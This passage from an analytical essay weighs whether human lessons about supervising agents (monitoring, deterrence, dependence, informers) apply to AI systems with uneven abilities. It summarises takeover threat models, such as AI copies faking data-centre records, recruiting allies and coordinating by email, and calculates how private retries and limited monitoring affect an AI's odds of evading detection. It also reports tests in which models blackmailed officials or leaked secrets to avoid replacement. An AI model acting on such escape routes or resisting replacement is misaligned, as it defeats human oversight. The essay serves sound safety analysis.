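3. AI abilities improve at different speeds, so the first system to have all of those abilities will still be bad at plenty of other things.
4. An AI system's failures are therefore reassuring only if it would need the missing ability to escape control.

Almost everyone would agree that some abilities matter more for power than others, but people disagree about which abilities are enough for power and how many of them there are.

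### Winning with a weakness

Board games show that an agent can win without an ability that every strong human player has. When a chess program first beat the world champion, the best grandmasters probably still had better intuition about positions. The program won because it could examine far more moves.

Go is a more striking case. In 2023 an amateur player, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program stronger than any human professional. He slowly surrounded a group of its stones with a large loop of his own while drawing its play to other parts of the board. The program didn't respond to the threat, which a decent human player would have noticed. Before anyone discovered this weakness, most people would have assumed that a player had to recognize such threats to beat the best humans.

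The Go result is also mildly encouraging, since it shows that people can beat a superhuman system once they know where it is weak. But researchers used another program, which played more than a million games against KataGo, to find the weakness that Pelrine exploited.

Games may be a poor guide to power, though. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that chess has misled people about this. More computing power always helps in chess because the rules are simple and a player can see the whole board. Running an organisation or inventing a technology depends at least as much on knowledge as on computing power, and knowledge of one field does not substitute for knowledge of another. The essay therefore predicts many AI systems with different strengths and weaknesses, none of them able to take over the world.

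### What the authors think is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up an influential list of abilities that would give an AI power. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarises it in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). Bostrom imagines a system that can design better AI, hack into software around the world, manipulate people, make a fortune, plan better than any human, and develop cheap weapons that can overpower armies.

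Karnofsky thinks AI could defeat humanity without being superhuman at any of these. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and asks how many copies its developer could run. Using estimates adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the system takes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then support

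$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds of work} \approx 300\ \text{million years of work.}$$

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent computers to run more copies. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

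The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation training takes, and a developer can run more copies of a system that takes more computation to train. If training took a thousand times less computation but running a copy took just as much as before, the developer could initially run about 300,000 copies, which is closer to the workforce of a large company.

The arithmetic shows that a huge AI workforce could be affordable, but not that it would win. To support that further claim, Karnofsky sketches ways for AI systems to avoid being switched off. They might get human allies to rent property and servers for them, or fake a company's data-centre records so that the centre appears to be working normally. He calls these sketches speculative and leaves the question of why AI systems would turn on people at all for later essays.

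Karnofsky's AI has fairly even abilities. It lacks a body, but it has human-like skill at research, planning and every other kind of computer work. Its decisive advantage is the number of copies it can make, and his overview of the AI essays on Cold Takes describes quick self-copying as crucial. His argument would make human lessons unreliable for a broadly competent agent that can copy itself, but it doesn't directly apply to an agent that can prove theorems yet forgets what it was doing.

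Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the AI researchers who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, seem at first to require even broader abilities. In an interview with Persuasion, Soares defined superintelligence as AI that is better than the best human at every mental task. Such a system would have no mental weaknesses for people to rely on.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a lower threshold on the book's website. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they write that their argument requires only that AI systems keep getting better at "predicting and steering the world" until they surpass people. They accept that AI could remain worse than people at something like long-term memory and still make a large jump in practical ability. Another page, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, mentions scientific discovery, technological development, social manipulation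 and strategic planning as tasks where superhuman AI would matter.

In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also address the objection that intelligence is many separate skills. They concede that two siblings are hard to rank if one is better at composing music and the other at writing novels. But they say it seems silly to call the siblings equals if one is better at one thing and the other at two thousand things. That is a fair point about an agent with broad advantages, but an agent with a handful of superhuman abilities is closer to the sibling who is better at one thing.

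Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence is the difference between people and chimpanzees. Over the last thirty years, 77 people and no chimpanzees have won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, although human brains are similar to chimpanzee brains and only three or four times larger. This is good evidence that better thinking can bring enormous power, but weak evidence that a few abilities are enough, because people outdo chimpanzees at nearly every mental task. They themselves say that nobody knows which change in the human brain made the difference.

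People who hold this view use an analogy with nuclear fission to explain how a small improvement could matter so much. Suppose a lump of uranium contains 1,000 free neutrons, and each neutron produces 0.99 new ones on average. After a thousand rounds, the reaction has almost certainly died out. If each neutron produces 1.01 instead, there will be about 21 million. An AI system held back by one missing ability might similarly become much more powerful soon after developers add it. If so, people could not safely wait for AI to match them at everything before worrying. But the analogy doesn't show whether a particular weakness is the one holding AI back.

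### Actions nobody thought of

An agent might need fewer abilities if it can do something its principal has never considered. The homeowner in the gutter example considered only careful and rushed work. Her £25 bonus for gutters that don't overflow was just enough to make careful work worth the man's while.

But he could also remove the gutters, which would guarantee him the bonus because there would be nothing to overflow. If removing them takes £5 worth of his time, he gains £20, compared with £12.50 for careful work, and she needs new gutters. Her calculation was correct for the two actions she had considered, but she could not have learned from it that there was a third.

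Most economic models of agency have the same limitation. Carlier and Davidson conclude that such models rule out the danger of a catastrophic surprise by assumption and so are not evidence against it.

They illustrate the danger with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it invents a catalyst that does so through an extremely fast chemical reaction. The reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everybody slowly suffocates.

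A few economists have modelled principals who don't know everything the agent can do. In one model, a worker improves his short-term results in a way his employer doesn't know is possible, and this reduces her future profits. Carlier and Davidson thought they learned little from such models, because the result follows almost directly from the assumption. They also pointed out that economists would have to guess what actions a superintelligent system could take.

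Hanson, whose economic case for human lessons Carlier and Davidson were examining, objected that supply and demand is a simple model too, and still useful. He argued that real principals are often unaware of things their agents can do, so people who think AI is different need to explain why its surprises would differ in kind or size. Carlier and Davidson agreed that a sudden, massive gap in intelligence would imply surprises on a scale people have not seen before. They accepted that this departure from past experience counts against the scenario, but thought such surprises followed fairly naturally from the gap.

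They are right that the standard models provide no evidence against catastrophic surprises, but the models provide no evidence for them either. Carlier and Davidson mention the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks developers can easily rule out harmful actions with simple terms in a system's objective. No agency model can show whether those terms would cover every harmful action.

The ocean catalyst is the best example here for the claim that a few superhuman abilities are enough. The machine needs to be superhuman only at chemistry. It doesn't have to hack anything or deceive anybody, and limits on its access wouldn't help much, because people wanted it to recommend a catalyst.

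Ordinary precautions might still work. Before treating an ocean, chemists would presumably try the catalyst in a sealed tank, where they could see the oxygen level falling. They could do this without understanding how the machine came up with the catalyst. The test would miss the harm if nobody thought to measure oxygen, or if the harm took decades to appear.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a sufficiently intelligent system could find ways to win that no human has imagined. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes a scenario from their book in which an AI releases a seemingly mild virus that causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to the AI for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this scenario is only an illustration.

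It is reasonable to expect a far more capable opponent to find a plan nobody has imagined. A club chess player can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without predicting a single move, but his confidence comes from a long record of games between strong and weak players. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems trying to take power, so the possibility of an unimagined plan can't show that any particular set of abilities is enough to carry one out.

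### Great skill without common sense

Russell's machine might not understand that people need the oxygen. If so, it is an example of what Morris and colleagues call the "Golem Problem". They take the image from the statistician Richard McElreath, who compares scientific models to the golem of Prague, a clay giant in Jewish legend that is very strong and follows orders literally.

Morris and colleagues worry that a system with brilliant coding or science skills but little awareness of context might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. They also think this could make misuse more likely, presumably because the system wouldn't recognise what somebody wanted its work for.

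Unlike an agent that deliberately seizes power, a golem isn't trying to gain anything at its principal's expense, and it has no reason to hide what it is doing. Supervision could therefore work quite well, provided the supervisor recognises the danger in time. Threats wouldn't work, because an agent that doesn't foresee the harm won't expect to be punished for it.

More common sense would help with the Golem Problem, because an AI system that understood people better would be less likely to suffocate them by accident. It could also make deliberate wrongdoing worse, since the system would be better at working out what people would notice. An AI accident is therefore poor evidence that the same system could plan and carry out a takeover.

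### Does the list stay short?

When people describe how an AI could succeed with only a few abilities, the list of abilities it needs tends to grow. Karnofsky considers what might happen if people deliberately ran very few human-level AI systems. One system could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, which requires only skill at hacking. It could then recruit human allies, make money and rent more servers, while appearing to be an ordinary group of people running a trading business. For that, it would also have to be good at recruiting, trading, managing and keeping a secret.

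Bostrom's list has the same problem. Planning an undetected takeover requires accurately tracking what many people know over a long period, which is close to the long-horizon coherence that AI systems lack in 2026. A person with all six abilities would seem extraordinarily capable in general, rather than a specialist with a few odd talents.

Yudkowsky has himself rejected the image of AI as a savant. In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, he writes that the model for intelligence is an ordinary human being, not Dustin Hoffman's character in *Rain Man*, who is brilliant with numbers but can't live independently. He answers people who ask where an AI would get money or guns by saying that human intelligence invented both. That answer works for an agent with something like the full range of human thought. At the other extreme, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes that the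 cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

Morris and colleagues take a position between these extremes. They call a system's general ability its floor, and the strongest abilities that rise above it spikes. If the floor is very low, they expect even large spikes to have little effect on society, because a system probably needs at least some memory or planning skill to use its mathematical ability. With a higher floor, a few spikes might cause major changes well before AI matches people at everything, though they don't know how high the floor has to be.

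Defenders of the short list can reply that numbers and speed make up for missing abilities, as they did in chess. This is plausible when an AI system can test its attempts in private. Suppose each attempt to find a flaw in a piece of software has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, 500 of them will find at least one flaw with probability

$$1-0.99^{500} \approx 0.993.$$

Many copies of a mediocre searcher can therefore match a brilliant one. But the copies come from the same system and are likely to share its weaknesses. If none of them can detect a certain kind of flaw, adding more copies won't help find it.

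Numbers help less when a failed attempt can alert people. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, gets the system caught with probability $d$, and otherwise leaves it free to try again. Even with unlimited attempts, its chance of succeeding before anybody catches it is

$$\frac{s}{s+d}.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 4% chance of being caught, the system succeeds before it is caught only 20% of the time, no matter how many copies it has. It can improve its odds by practising where nobody is watching, or by getting better at the task it was bad at.

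Specialised AI systems could also pool their strengths, making the group broadly capable even if each member is narrow. This weakens the argument that such systems would be unable to take over. Karnofsky argues that having many AI systems in different hands offers little protection if they coordinate against people. Cold Takes suggests that they could, for example, open email accounts and write to each other. That would let them communicate, but it doesn't explain why systems built by rival companies would share a goal.

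Skill at AI research could keep the list shortest of all, because a system that was good at little else might build a successor with the abilities it lacked. People would still slow it down wherever it needed their help. If AI did nine-tenths of the research work a hundred times faster and people did the rest at their old speed, research as a whole would go

$$\frac{1}{0.1+0.9/100} \approx 9.2$$

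times faster. That might be enough to automate the remaining tenth fairly soon. But the successor would then be the agent that escaped human checks, and it might not be very jagged.

How many advanced abilities an AI system needs to be dangerous also depends on the defences against it. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* includes scenarios in which AI systems are dangerous without some advanced abilities, but it argues that the odds of AI winning a conflict with humanity are not fixed. A system that is merely good at hacking could copy itself onto thousands of badly protected servers. If the servers' owners fixed the security flaws first, it would need better hacking skills or a person willing to give it a password.

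## The view that each lesson must be tested against the abilities it needs

Speed cameras slow down drivers who can read a warning sign and can't disable a camera. Nearly every driver meets both conditions, so nobody thinks of them as conditions. An AI system with uneven abilities might meet neither, because it could overlook the sign and still be able to switch off the camera.

People who hold the third view think most lessons about people have conditions like this. A lesson holds for agents who are able enough in one way and not too able in another, and people almost always fall within that range. Knowing whether AI in general is weak or strong is therefore little help in deciding whether a lesson applies to a particular AI system. That depends on why the lesson is true of people and whether the same reason applies to the system.

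### How analogies support conclusions

Applying a human lesson to AI is an argument from analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), such an argument starts from accepted similarities between two things and concludes that they are alike in some further way. The similarities can support the conclusion strongly or weakly, but they generally don't make it certain.

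Suppose a landlord's last tenant was a red-haired nurse who paid her rent on time for six years. Two people now want the flat. One has red hair and no job, and the other is a bald hospital porter. The porter is the safer choice, because a steady wage helps to explain why the nurse paid on time and red hair doesn't.

In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the likenesses between two cases from the connections within each case, such as the connection between a steady wage and paying rent on time. A likeness supports the conclusion only if it is part of such a connection. Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, similarly requires a good analogical argument to state a clear relationship that can generalise. Differences count in the same way. The porter's baldness is irrelevant, but a recent resignation would matter a lot because it would end his steady wage.

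The two cases can otherwise be very different. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds among different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. So neither an AI system's lack of a body, wage or childhood nor its ability to chat like a colleague is enough to show whether a human lesson applies to it.

This test is hard to apply because people often don't know why a lesson holds even among humans. Customers of German computer repair shops lost only modest sums. This may be because they could see whether the laptop started, because the shops wanted good reviews, or because many technicians were honest. Each explanation would apply to a different set of AI systems.

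In a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran notes that arguments from analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, so people typically use them in areas they don't yet understand well. AI is one such area, but the weakness of analogies also suggests that a good direct test of an AI system should outweigh any comparison with ministers or mechanics.

### What each lesson needs

The table applies this test to the five human lessons.

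| Lesson | What the people in charge must be able to do | What the agent must be like | What breaks the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the work | Tell good work from bad more cheaply than by redoing it | Unable to fake the signs of good work | Work that nobody understands, too much work to read, or convincing fakes |
| Reward and punish | Notice bad conduct and control something the agent wants | Able to connect what it does now with what happens to it later | An agent that wants nothing they control, forgets the threat, or can evade it |
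| Keep the agent dependent on others | Recognise a request they should refuse, and afford to refuse it | Unable to do some essential part of the job alone | An agent that learns to do that part, finds another helper, or tricks the current one |
| Make plotting risky | Protect and reward informers | In need of accomplices who might talk, and able to judge its chances | Accomplices that are copies of the agent, or an agent that misjudges the risk |
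| Do not infer conduct under power from conduct without it | Notice when the agent's power has grown | Able to tell when it lacks power, and to behave differently then | An agent that can't tell, or can't keep up an act |

Several of these lessons fail when the agent is too capable. Levent Alpöge can't fully monitor work he doesn't yet understand, even though his name is on the proof. A threat does little to deter an agent that can hide what it did.

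In Egorov and Sonin's model, a minister with poor judgement stays out of plots because he knows he can't tell which ones are likely to succeed. A minister with equally poor judgement but great confidence would join doomed plots, which can still do serious damage. An AI system that is bad at estimating its own chances might behave more like the overconfident minister.

The last lesson, a warning, matters less if the agent can't fake good conduct, because its good conduct is then better evidence of what it will do later. The evidence still isn't conclusive, because new powers put an agent in situations it has never handled, and it may handle them badly even if it was never pretending.

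A lesson can also fail to apply to AI in a way that helps the principal. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) describes an economic model in which an employee makes less effort to learn about a decision if the boss has the final say and knows enough to use it. The boss may therefore do better by staying ignorant. An AI system that gathers information simply because its training made it do so would have no such reason to make less effort, so its principal could learn as much as she liked. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the problem could return with a system that plans strategically, which might withhold information to prevent people from overruling it.

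One proposed way to identify a system with the wrong goals comes from hiring. Employers can use education to sort job applicants if studying is sufficiently harder for less able people. Similarly, if being overruled sets back a badly aligned system more than a well-aligned one, a system's willingness to ask for human input signals its goals. This would work on a system that cares mostly about its current task, but one that plans far ahead might let people overrule it for a year to earn their trust.

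### Threats the agent forgets

A threat works only if the agent has it in mind when deciding what to do. Suppose breaking a rule gains an agent $g$, the principal catches it with probability $d$, and being caught costs it $L$. An agent that weighs this up obeys the rule if

$$dL > g.$$

The usual remedy for disobedience is to raise $d$ or $L$. But suppose the agent considers the threat in only a fraction $r$ of its decisions, and otherwise acts as if there were no threat. Then it breaks the rule at least a fraction $1-r$ of the time, however large the penalty. If $r$ is 0.98 and the agent faces 200 tempting decisions during a long job, it breaks the rule about four times on average.

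People forget rules too, but they tend to remember a penalty that is frightening enough. An AI system may forget a rule because the instruction came too long ago, however frightening the penalty. Repeating the rule before each decision would help, as would software that blocks the forbidden action, but neither precaution is a form of deterrence.

Some human penalties don't depend on a person keeping track of their own future. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people avoid wrongdoing partly because they would feel guilty or ashamed. They think fines and lost reputations are difficult to apply to AI, but that guilt has a natural equivalent. A developer could build a system that counts a loss whenever it predicts people would judge an action wrongful. The system would need to understand what people disapprove of. This is a different ability from keeping track of its own future, and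 language models may have more of it.

### Instructions that leave things out

Principals also rely on agents to understand what they didn't say, because in practice nobody can write what economists call a complete contingent contract. Such a contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, but people can't think of everything, writing more terms takes effort, and a court can't verify some of the things that matter.

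Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI developers have the same problem with reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's behaviour. Their example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because its reward depends only on carrying boxes.

Now suppose a company hires a person to carry the boxes, under a contract that pays her per box and doesn't mention vases. She walks around the vase. Her contract has an implied term against breaking things, and she knows that if she broke the vase, her employer might charge her for it or fire her, and she would feel bad about breaking it.

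Writing "do not break vases" into the robot's reward wouldn't solve the general problem. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody cares about a vase. But if the vase is sacred and the injured people believe breaking it will anger the gods, they care a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI to have the human worker's ability to predict how the people around her would react, whatever their values are, rather than a fixed list of values.

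This was a harder problem for the robots of 2019 than it is for the language models of 2026. A current model would presumably give the right answer if asked about the vase, but it might not think of that answer halfway through a job. One version of Claude ignored an offer of $100 for $15 drinks, though it could probably have explained what a profit was.

Managers constantly rely on implied terms, mostly without noticing. "Find me a cheaper supplier" is a reasonable instruction to an employee because she won't choose one that uses forced labour. The same instruction is dangerous when given to an agent that misses the implied terms, even if the agent is obedient and honest and has no other weakness.

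### What carries over from agency law

Lawyers have worked on these problems for centuries. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) examines how much of their work applies to AI. He draws on the economics of delegation and the common law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of that law, a computer program can't currently be an agent in the legal sense. Kolt uses the law as a source of ideas and doesn't claim that it already binds AI.

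Kolt finds that the problems carry over well. A user often can't tell beforehand whether an AI assistant can do a specialised job, or afterwards whether it did the job properly. Instructions are also ambiguous. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which customers it may target or how it may market to them.

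Loyalty is also a problem with AI agents, though the cause may differ. Human agents are disloyal mostly out of self-interest, and Kolt sees only limited, though growing, evidence of self-interest in AI. But private companies build the most advanced AI agents, so an agent could serve its developer at the user's expense even if it has no self-interest. Agents can also pass work to other agents. The law generally forbids this unless the principal appears to consent or there is an emergency, and Kolt thinks people could perhaps adapt the rule for AI.

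The usual solutions carry over less well. Incentives normally work through the agent's self-interest, and an AI system may not care about money. A developer could try to make it care, but Kolt cites Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to solve. Likewise, an AI system that valued its freedom would have a reason to fear punishment, but also to resist being shut down.

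Incentives may also address the wrong problem. Kolt argues that while the problem with people is motivation, the problem with AI agents is often competence. If a customer-service system gives a wrong answer because it lacks information about a policy, threatening it won't supply that information.

Monitoring AI agents is difficult because they can work faster than people can follow, and because people often delegate work they can't judge themselves. Other AI systems might help with monitoring, but they have their own weaknesses. Even good monitoring only identifies bad conduct, and somebody still has to stop it.

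Kolt's division between problems and solutions makes sense given the table. Many of the problems come from the principal's position, because she knows less than the agent and can't spell out everything she wants, whether the agent is a person, a company or a program. The solutions have to work on the agent, so they depend much more on what the agent is like.

AI agents are easier to supervise than people in one respect. Developers can make them keep detailed records automatically, and can often read the intermediate reasoning they write before acting. Kolt warns that this reasoning might not reflect how the system reached its decision, but people who hire human agents don't get even an imperfect written record of their thinking.

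### The case for using the economics anyway

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, are more optimistic about tools developed for human agents. They focus on systems in which one AI model divides a task among several others. They argue that the economic framework fits whenever the agent has information that is hard for the principal to observe and goals that differ from the principal's.

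The evidence for hidden information is strong. People can't easily interpret the calculations inside a language model, its written reasoning may be misleading, and checking everything can take longer than doing the task. An AI supervisor has more time than a human one, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and tends to lose information in long texts. So it may fail to monitor the work because it lacks the ability.

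The evidence for conflicting goals is more mixed. Rauba and colleagues cite simulated tests by Anthropic in which models from every developer sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors when there was no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. These results are good evidence that competence isn't the only problem. But a model that does this in a test designed to create a conflict may have no lasting goal of its own during ordinary work.

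They then sort scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its principal doesn't share, into two standard economic categories. If the system is already secretly acting against its principal, the problem is "moral hazard", as with an employee who slacks off when nobody is looking. If it behaves well until people give it more power, the problem is "adverse selection", as with a seller who hides a car's faults until the buyer has paid. They think the special terms AI researchers have invented for these cases are unnecessary.

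Borrowing the economists' terms is useful if their remedies also apply. A bonus for good results can deal with moral hazard, as in the gutter example, but only if the agent wants the bonus. A warranty can deal with adverse selection because a seller with a sound car can offer one cheaply, while a seller with a bad car expects to pay for repairs. An AI system has no obvious way to offer a warranty, since it owns nothing it could lose. Its developer could offer one, but a developer fooled by its system would offer one in good faith even if the system were bad.

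Rauba and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They say that a contract with an AI system is poorly defined, and suggest treating the system's public release as the start of the contract. They also respond to the objection that economic models assume rational agents, arguing that this assumption may fit AI better than people because developers explicitly train AI agents to optimise an objective.

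That reply seems hasty, because training a system to optimise an objective doesn't guarantee that it will pursue one consistently through a long task, as the aimless errors in the research from Anthropic's fellowship programme showed. An agent that makes such errors has plenty of hidden information, but it doesn't calculate as the agents in the economic models do, so an incentive designed for those agents might not affect it much.

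They have a stronger case for their other recommendation, which is to restrict what an agent can do. A spending limit, for example, works whether the agent is calculating or confused.

### Three constructed cases

The three systems below are invented. Each has roughly the abilities that AI has in 2026, but a different job.

An AI that maintains a bank's code submits 400 changes a day to the bank's payment software. Engineers run automated tests on every change and read 20 of them (5%), chosen at random.

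Auditors have long used samples like this to catch dishonest clerks. If a clerk falsifies one entry a day and auditors check 5% of entries, the chance that they find at least one false entry within 60 days is

$$1-0.95^{60} \approx 0.95.$$

But the system might need only one harmful change to give somebody access to the bank's accounts. If the automated tests miss that change, the engineers have a 5% chance of reading it, and they might not recognise the problem if they do. Watching the work is therefore effective against frequent small offences but mostly fails against a single serious one.

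The bank can threaten the company that sells the system, even though threatening the system itself would be no use. Kolt suggests assigning liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it, which would often make that company liable. He also cites a warning about applying agency law too simply. If firms were liable only for agents they controlled closely, they could escape liability by controlling them less.

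The system depends on people if every change needs a person's approval on equipment that it can't reach. It doesn't if the approval is only software on the same network, since the system is good at software. The risk of betrayal by an accomplice offers no protection, because the system doesn't need an accomplice. Its clean record from a year of fixing typing errors is weak evidence of what it would do with access to the payments.

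A furniture maker uses an AI to negotiate supply contracts with 40 timber and fabric suppliers over several months. The AI is excellent at analysing prices, but it gradually loses track of what it has promised each supplier.

A purchasing manager can read each contract an AI negotiates and compare the prices with last year's, so watching it works about as well as watching a human negotiator. She should be more careful about contradictions, because a person who promised one supplier exclusive rights in March would probably remember it in June, and an AI might not.

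Rewarding only what is easy to measure can also lead to bad choices. Suppose a tough approach saves a company £100,000 on price but causes late deliveries that cost £130,000, while a gentler approach saves £70,000 and causes delays that cost £10,000. The gentler approach leaves the company £60,000 better off and the tough one leaves it £30,000 worse off, but a system scored only on price will choose the tough one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point to the economists' answer, which is to weaken the reward for what is easy to measure so that the agent doesn't neglect what isn't. This lesson holds for AI because it depends on what the principal can measure, and the developer can apply it through the system's score, so the system doesn't have to want money.

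The threat of lost business next year is much less useful. It keeps a human negotiator honest because she expects to deal with the same suppliers again, but this system may not connect one year's negotiation with the next.

For now, the AI still depends on people, because somebody has to keep the record of promises and sign the contracts. A bribe from a supplier would normally be risky, since either side could report the other. That protection is weaker if the supplier also uses AI. Kolt notes that both sides could use agents built and run by the same company, and warns about collusion between agents. But a system that forgets its public arrangements would also have trouble maintaining a secret one for months.

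In one case, a warehouse robot can follow spoken instructions and plan a route but is clumsy with soft or oddly shaped objects. Its supervisor could do the job herself and can see when it drops a box, so the lesson about watching powerful agents applies better here than in either of the other cases.

She doesn't need to deter the robot, because she has a fence, a speed limit and a stop button. Implied terms are the bigger worry, because the robot may stack a heavy box on a crate of eggs if nobody has told it not to. A good record in one warehouse also doesn't show that it will cope with the layout of another.

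The robot also depends on people to repair it and clear jams. But if one program controlled every robot in 30 warehouses, the company would depend on the program too, because switching it off would stop deliveries. Kolt mentions this dependence as a reason why dismissal, the simplest penalty in agency law, may be too expensive to use. Employers have the same problem with an employee who is the only one who understands the accounts, although one person rarely works at so many sites at once.

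### Jobs are the wrong categories

The main objection to this view is that AI strengths and weaknesses don't follow human job categories. The three cases assume that a system is good at "coding" or bad at "long negotiations". The skills that make up a job usually occur together in people, so an employer can infer a lot from a job title, but they may not occur together in AI. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, GPT-4 handled the spreadsheet but missed the clue in the interviews, although both were part of a single assignment that a manager would have called strategy.

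A lesson can therefore be put in the wrong category. For example, the system might make its worst mistakes in simple changes, but the bank might conclude that its engineers can safely skim those and concentrate on the hard ones, because that is where a good programmer makes mistakes.

The law has the same problem. Under the *Restatement*, an agent must show the care and competence normal for agents in similar circumstances, taking account of any special skills. Kolt notes that this would hold an AI system built for a particular field to a higher standard than a general one. He worries that, to escape liability, rich developers would leave specialised systems to companies with less money for safety. The standard is also hard to apply to a system whose skill is uneven within its field. A court can reasonably expect a heart surgeon to be able to read a dosage label, but a medical AI's skill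 at diagnosis is much weaker evidence that it can read one.

Sorting lessons by ability instead of by job helps only partly, because lists of abilities also come from studying people. In an AI system, "keeping track of its own future" may be several separate abilities. The system might plan well within one conversation, do tolerably with written notes, and retain nothing from one week to the next.

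Testing the condition that the lesson depends on would be better. The furniture maker could run the same simulated negotiation many times, announce a penalty for broken promises at the start of half the runs, and compare how many promises the system breaks in the third month with and without the penalty. If the penalty makes no difference, the lesson about deterrence doesn't apply to this system, and the name of the missing ability hardly matters.

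A company could put an AI negotiator through the same three months 50 times, which would be impossible with a human. Kolt points out that researchers can run experiments on AI agents that they could not run on people, and cites a study in which researchers deliberately built deceptive systems to test whether safeguards worked. Such tests have limits, especially if a system can tell that it is being tested. The results also apply only to the version that the company tested, which the developer may well have replaced by the third month.

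## Does weak coherence over long tasks limit the strong abilities?

The furniture maker's AI can analyse prices very well and still lose track of its promises by the third month. That makes it less useful than you would expect from its best ability, and perhaps less dangerous too. How much less depends on whether one mistake ruins the job and whether the system can try again.

### Tasks that fail at one weak link

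In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although nearly everything else on board was working. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory after the seal in his 1993 paper *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, which models production as a series of tasks that must all go well for the product to be worth much. A weak-link task is one that fails if any of its parts fails.

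Suppose a task has $n$ steps, a system gets each one right with probability $p$, and a mistake in one step doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. The system then completes the whole task with probability $p^n$. For a task with 32 steps,

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^{32} \approx 0.72.$$

A system that gets each step right 95% of the time looks very good to anyone watching a single step, but it fails the whole task four times out of five.

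The effect is harsher when abilities are uneven. Suppose a system gets each of 31 steps right 99.9% of the time, but the remaining step is a phone call to a suspicious clerk, which goes well only half the time. The system completes the task 48% of the time. Making the 31 strong steps perfect would raise its completion rate only to 50%, while raising the phone call's success rate to 90% would raise its completion rate to 87%. So in a weak-link task, superhuman skill at one step can't make up for a poor chance at another, and fixing the weak step helps most when everything else already works.

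Few real tasks are this strict. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick argues that a system is only as functional as its worst components. His example is a study in which GPT-4.1, with suitable prompting and support, reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical evidence. It did in two days what the researchers estimated was 12 years of human work. But it couldn't email trial authors to ask for unpublished data. Gaps like this caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to deal with them.

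A review with one missing dataset is still worth reading, and a person can send an email in five minutes. The weakness prevented full automation but removed very little of the benefit. A weakness seriously limits a strong ability only when nobody will supply the missing part, which is more likely when the agent is doing something its principal wouldn't approve of.

Agents can also catch and repair their mistakes. If a system gets 5% of steps wrong but repairs four-fifths of those errors, its effective success rate is 99% per step, and it completes the 32 steps 72% of the time instead of 19%. This seems to be a large part of how AI systems have improved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, attributes the growing length of tasks they can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. It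 also credits better reasoning and tool use.

### One attempt or many

A system that usually fails may still succeed eventually if it can keep trying. Ten independent attempts, each with a 19% chance, produce at least one success with probability

$$1-(1-0.19)^{10} \approx 0.88.$$

But if the first failure exposes the agent, there is no second attempt, and the chance stays at 19%.

| Success rate per step | A single attempt at 32 steps | At least one success in ten attempts |
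|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 88% |
| 99% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Human plotters are usually in the situation described in the middle column. A general who fails to capture the radio station can't try again. A thief at home guessing the password to a stolen laptop is closer to the right-hand column, because he can keep guessing unless the laptop locks him out. The lesson that plotting is risky therefore applies to an AI system where people can see a failure and penalize it, and applies less where the system can easily try again.

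Most plans would mix steps that can be retried with steps that can't. Suppose a system can repeat 30 of its 32 steps in private until they work, but has only one chance at the other two because people would notice a failure. If each attempt succeeds 95% of the time, the plan succeeds with probability $0.95^2$, or about 90%. If the people in charge put alarms on eight more steps, so that a failure at any of ten steps could expose the system, its chance of success would drop to about 60%, even though no step had become harder.

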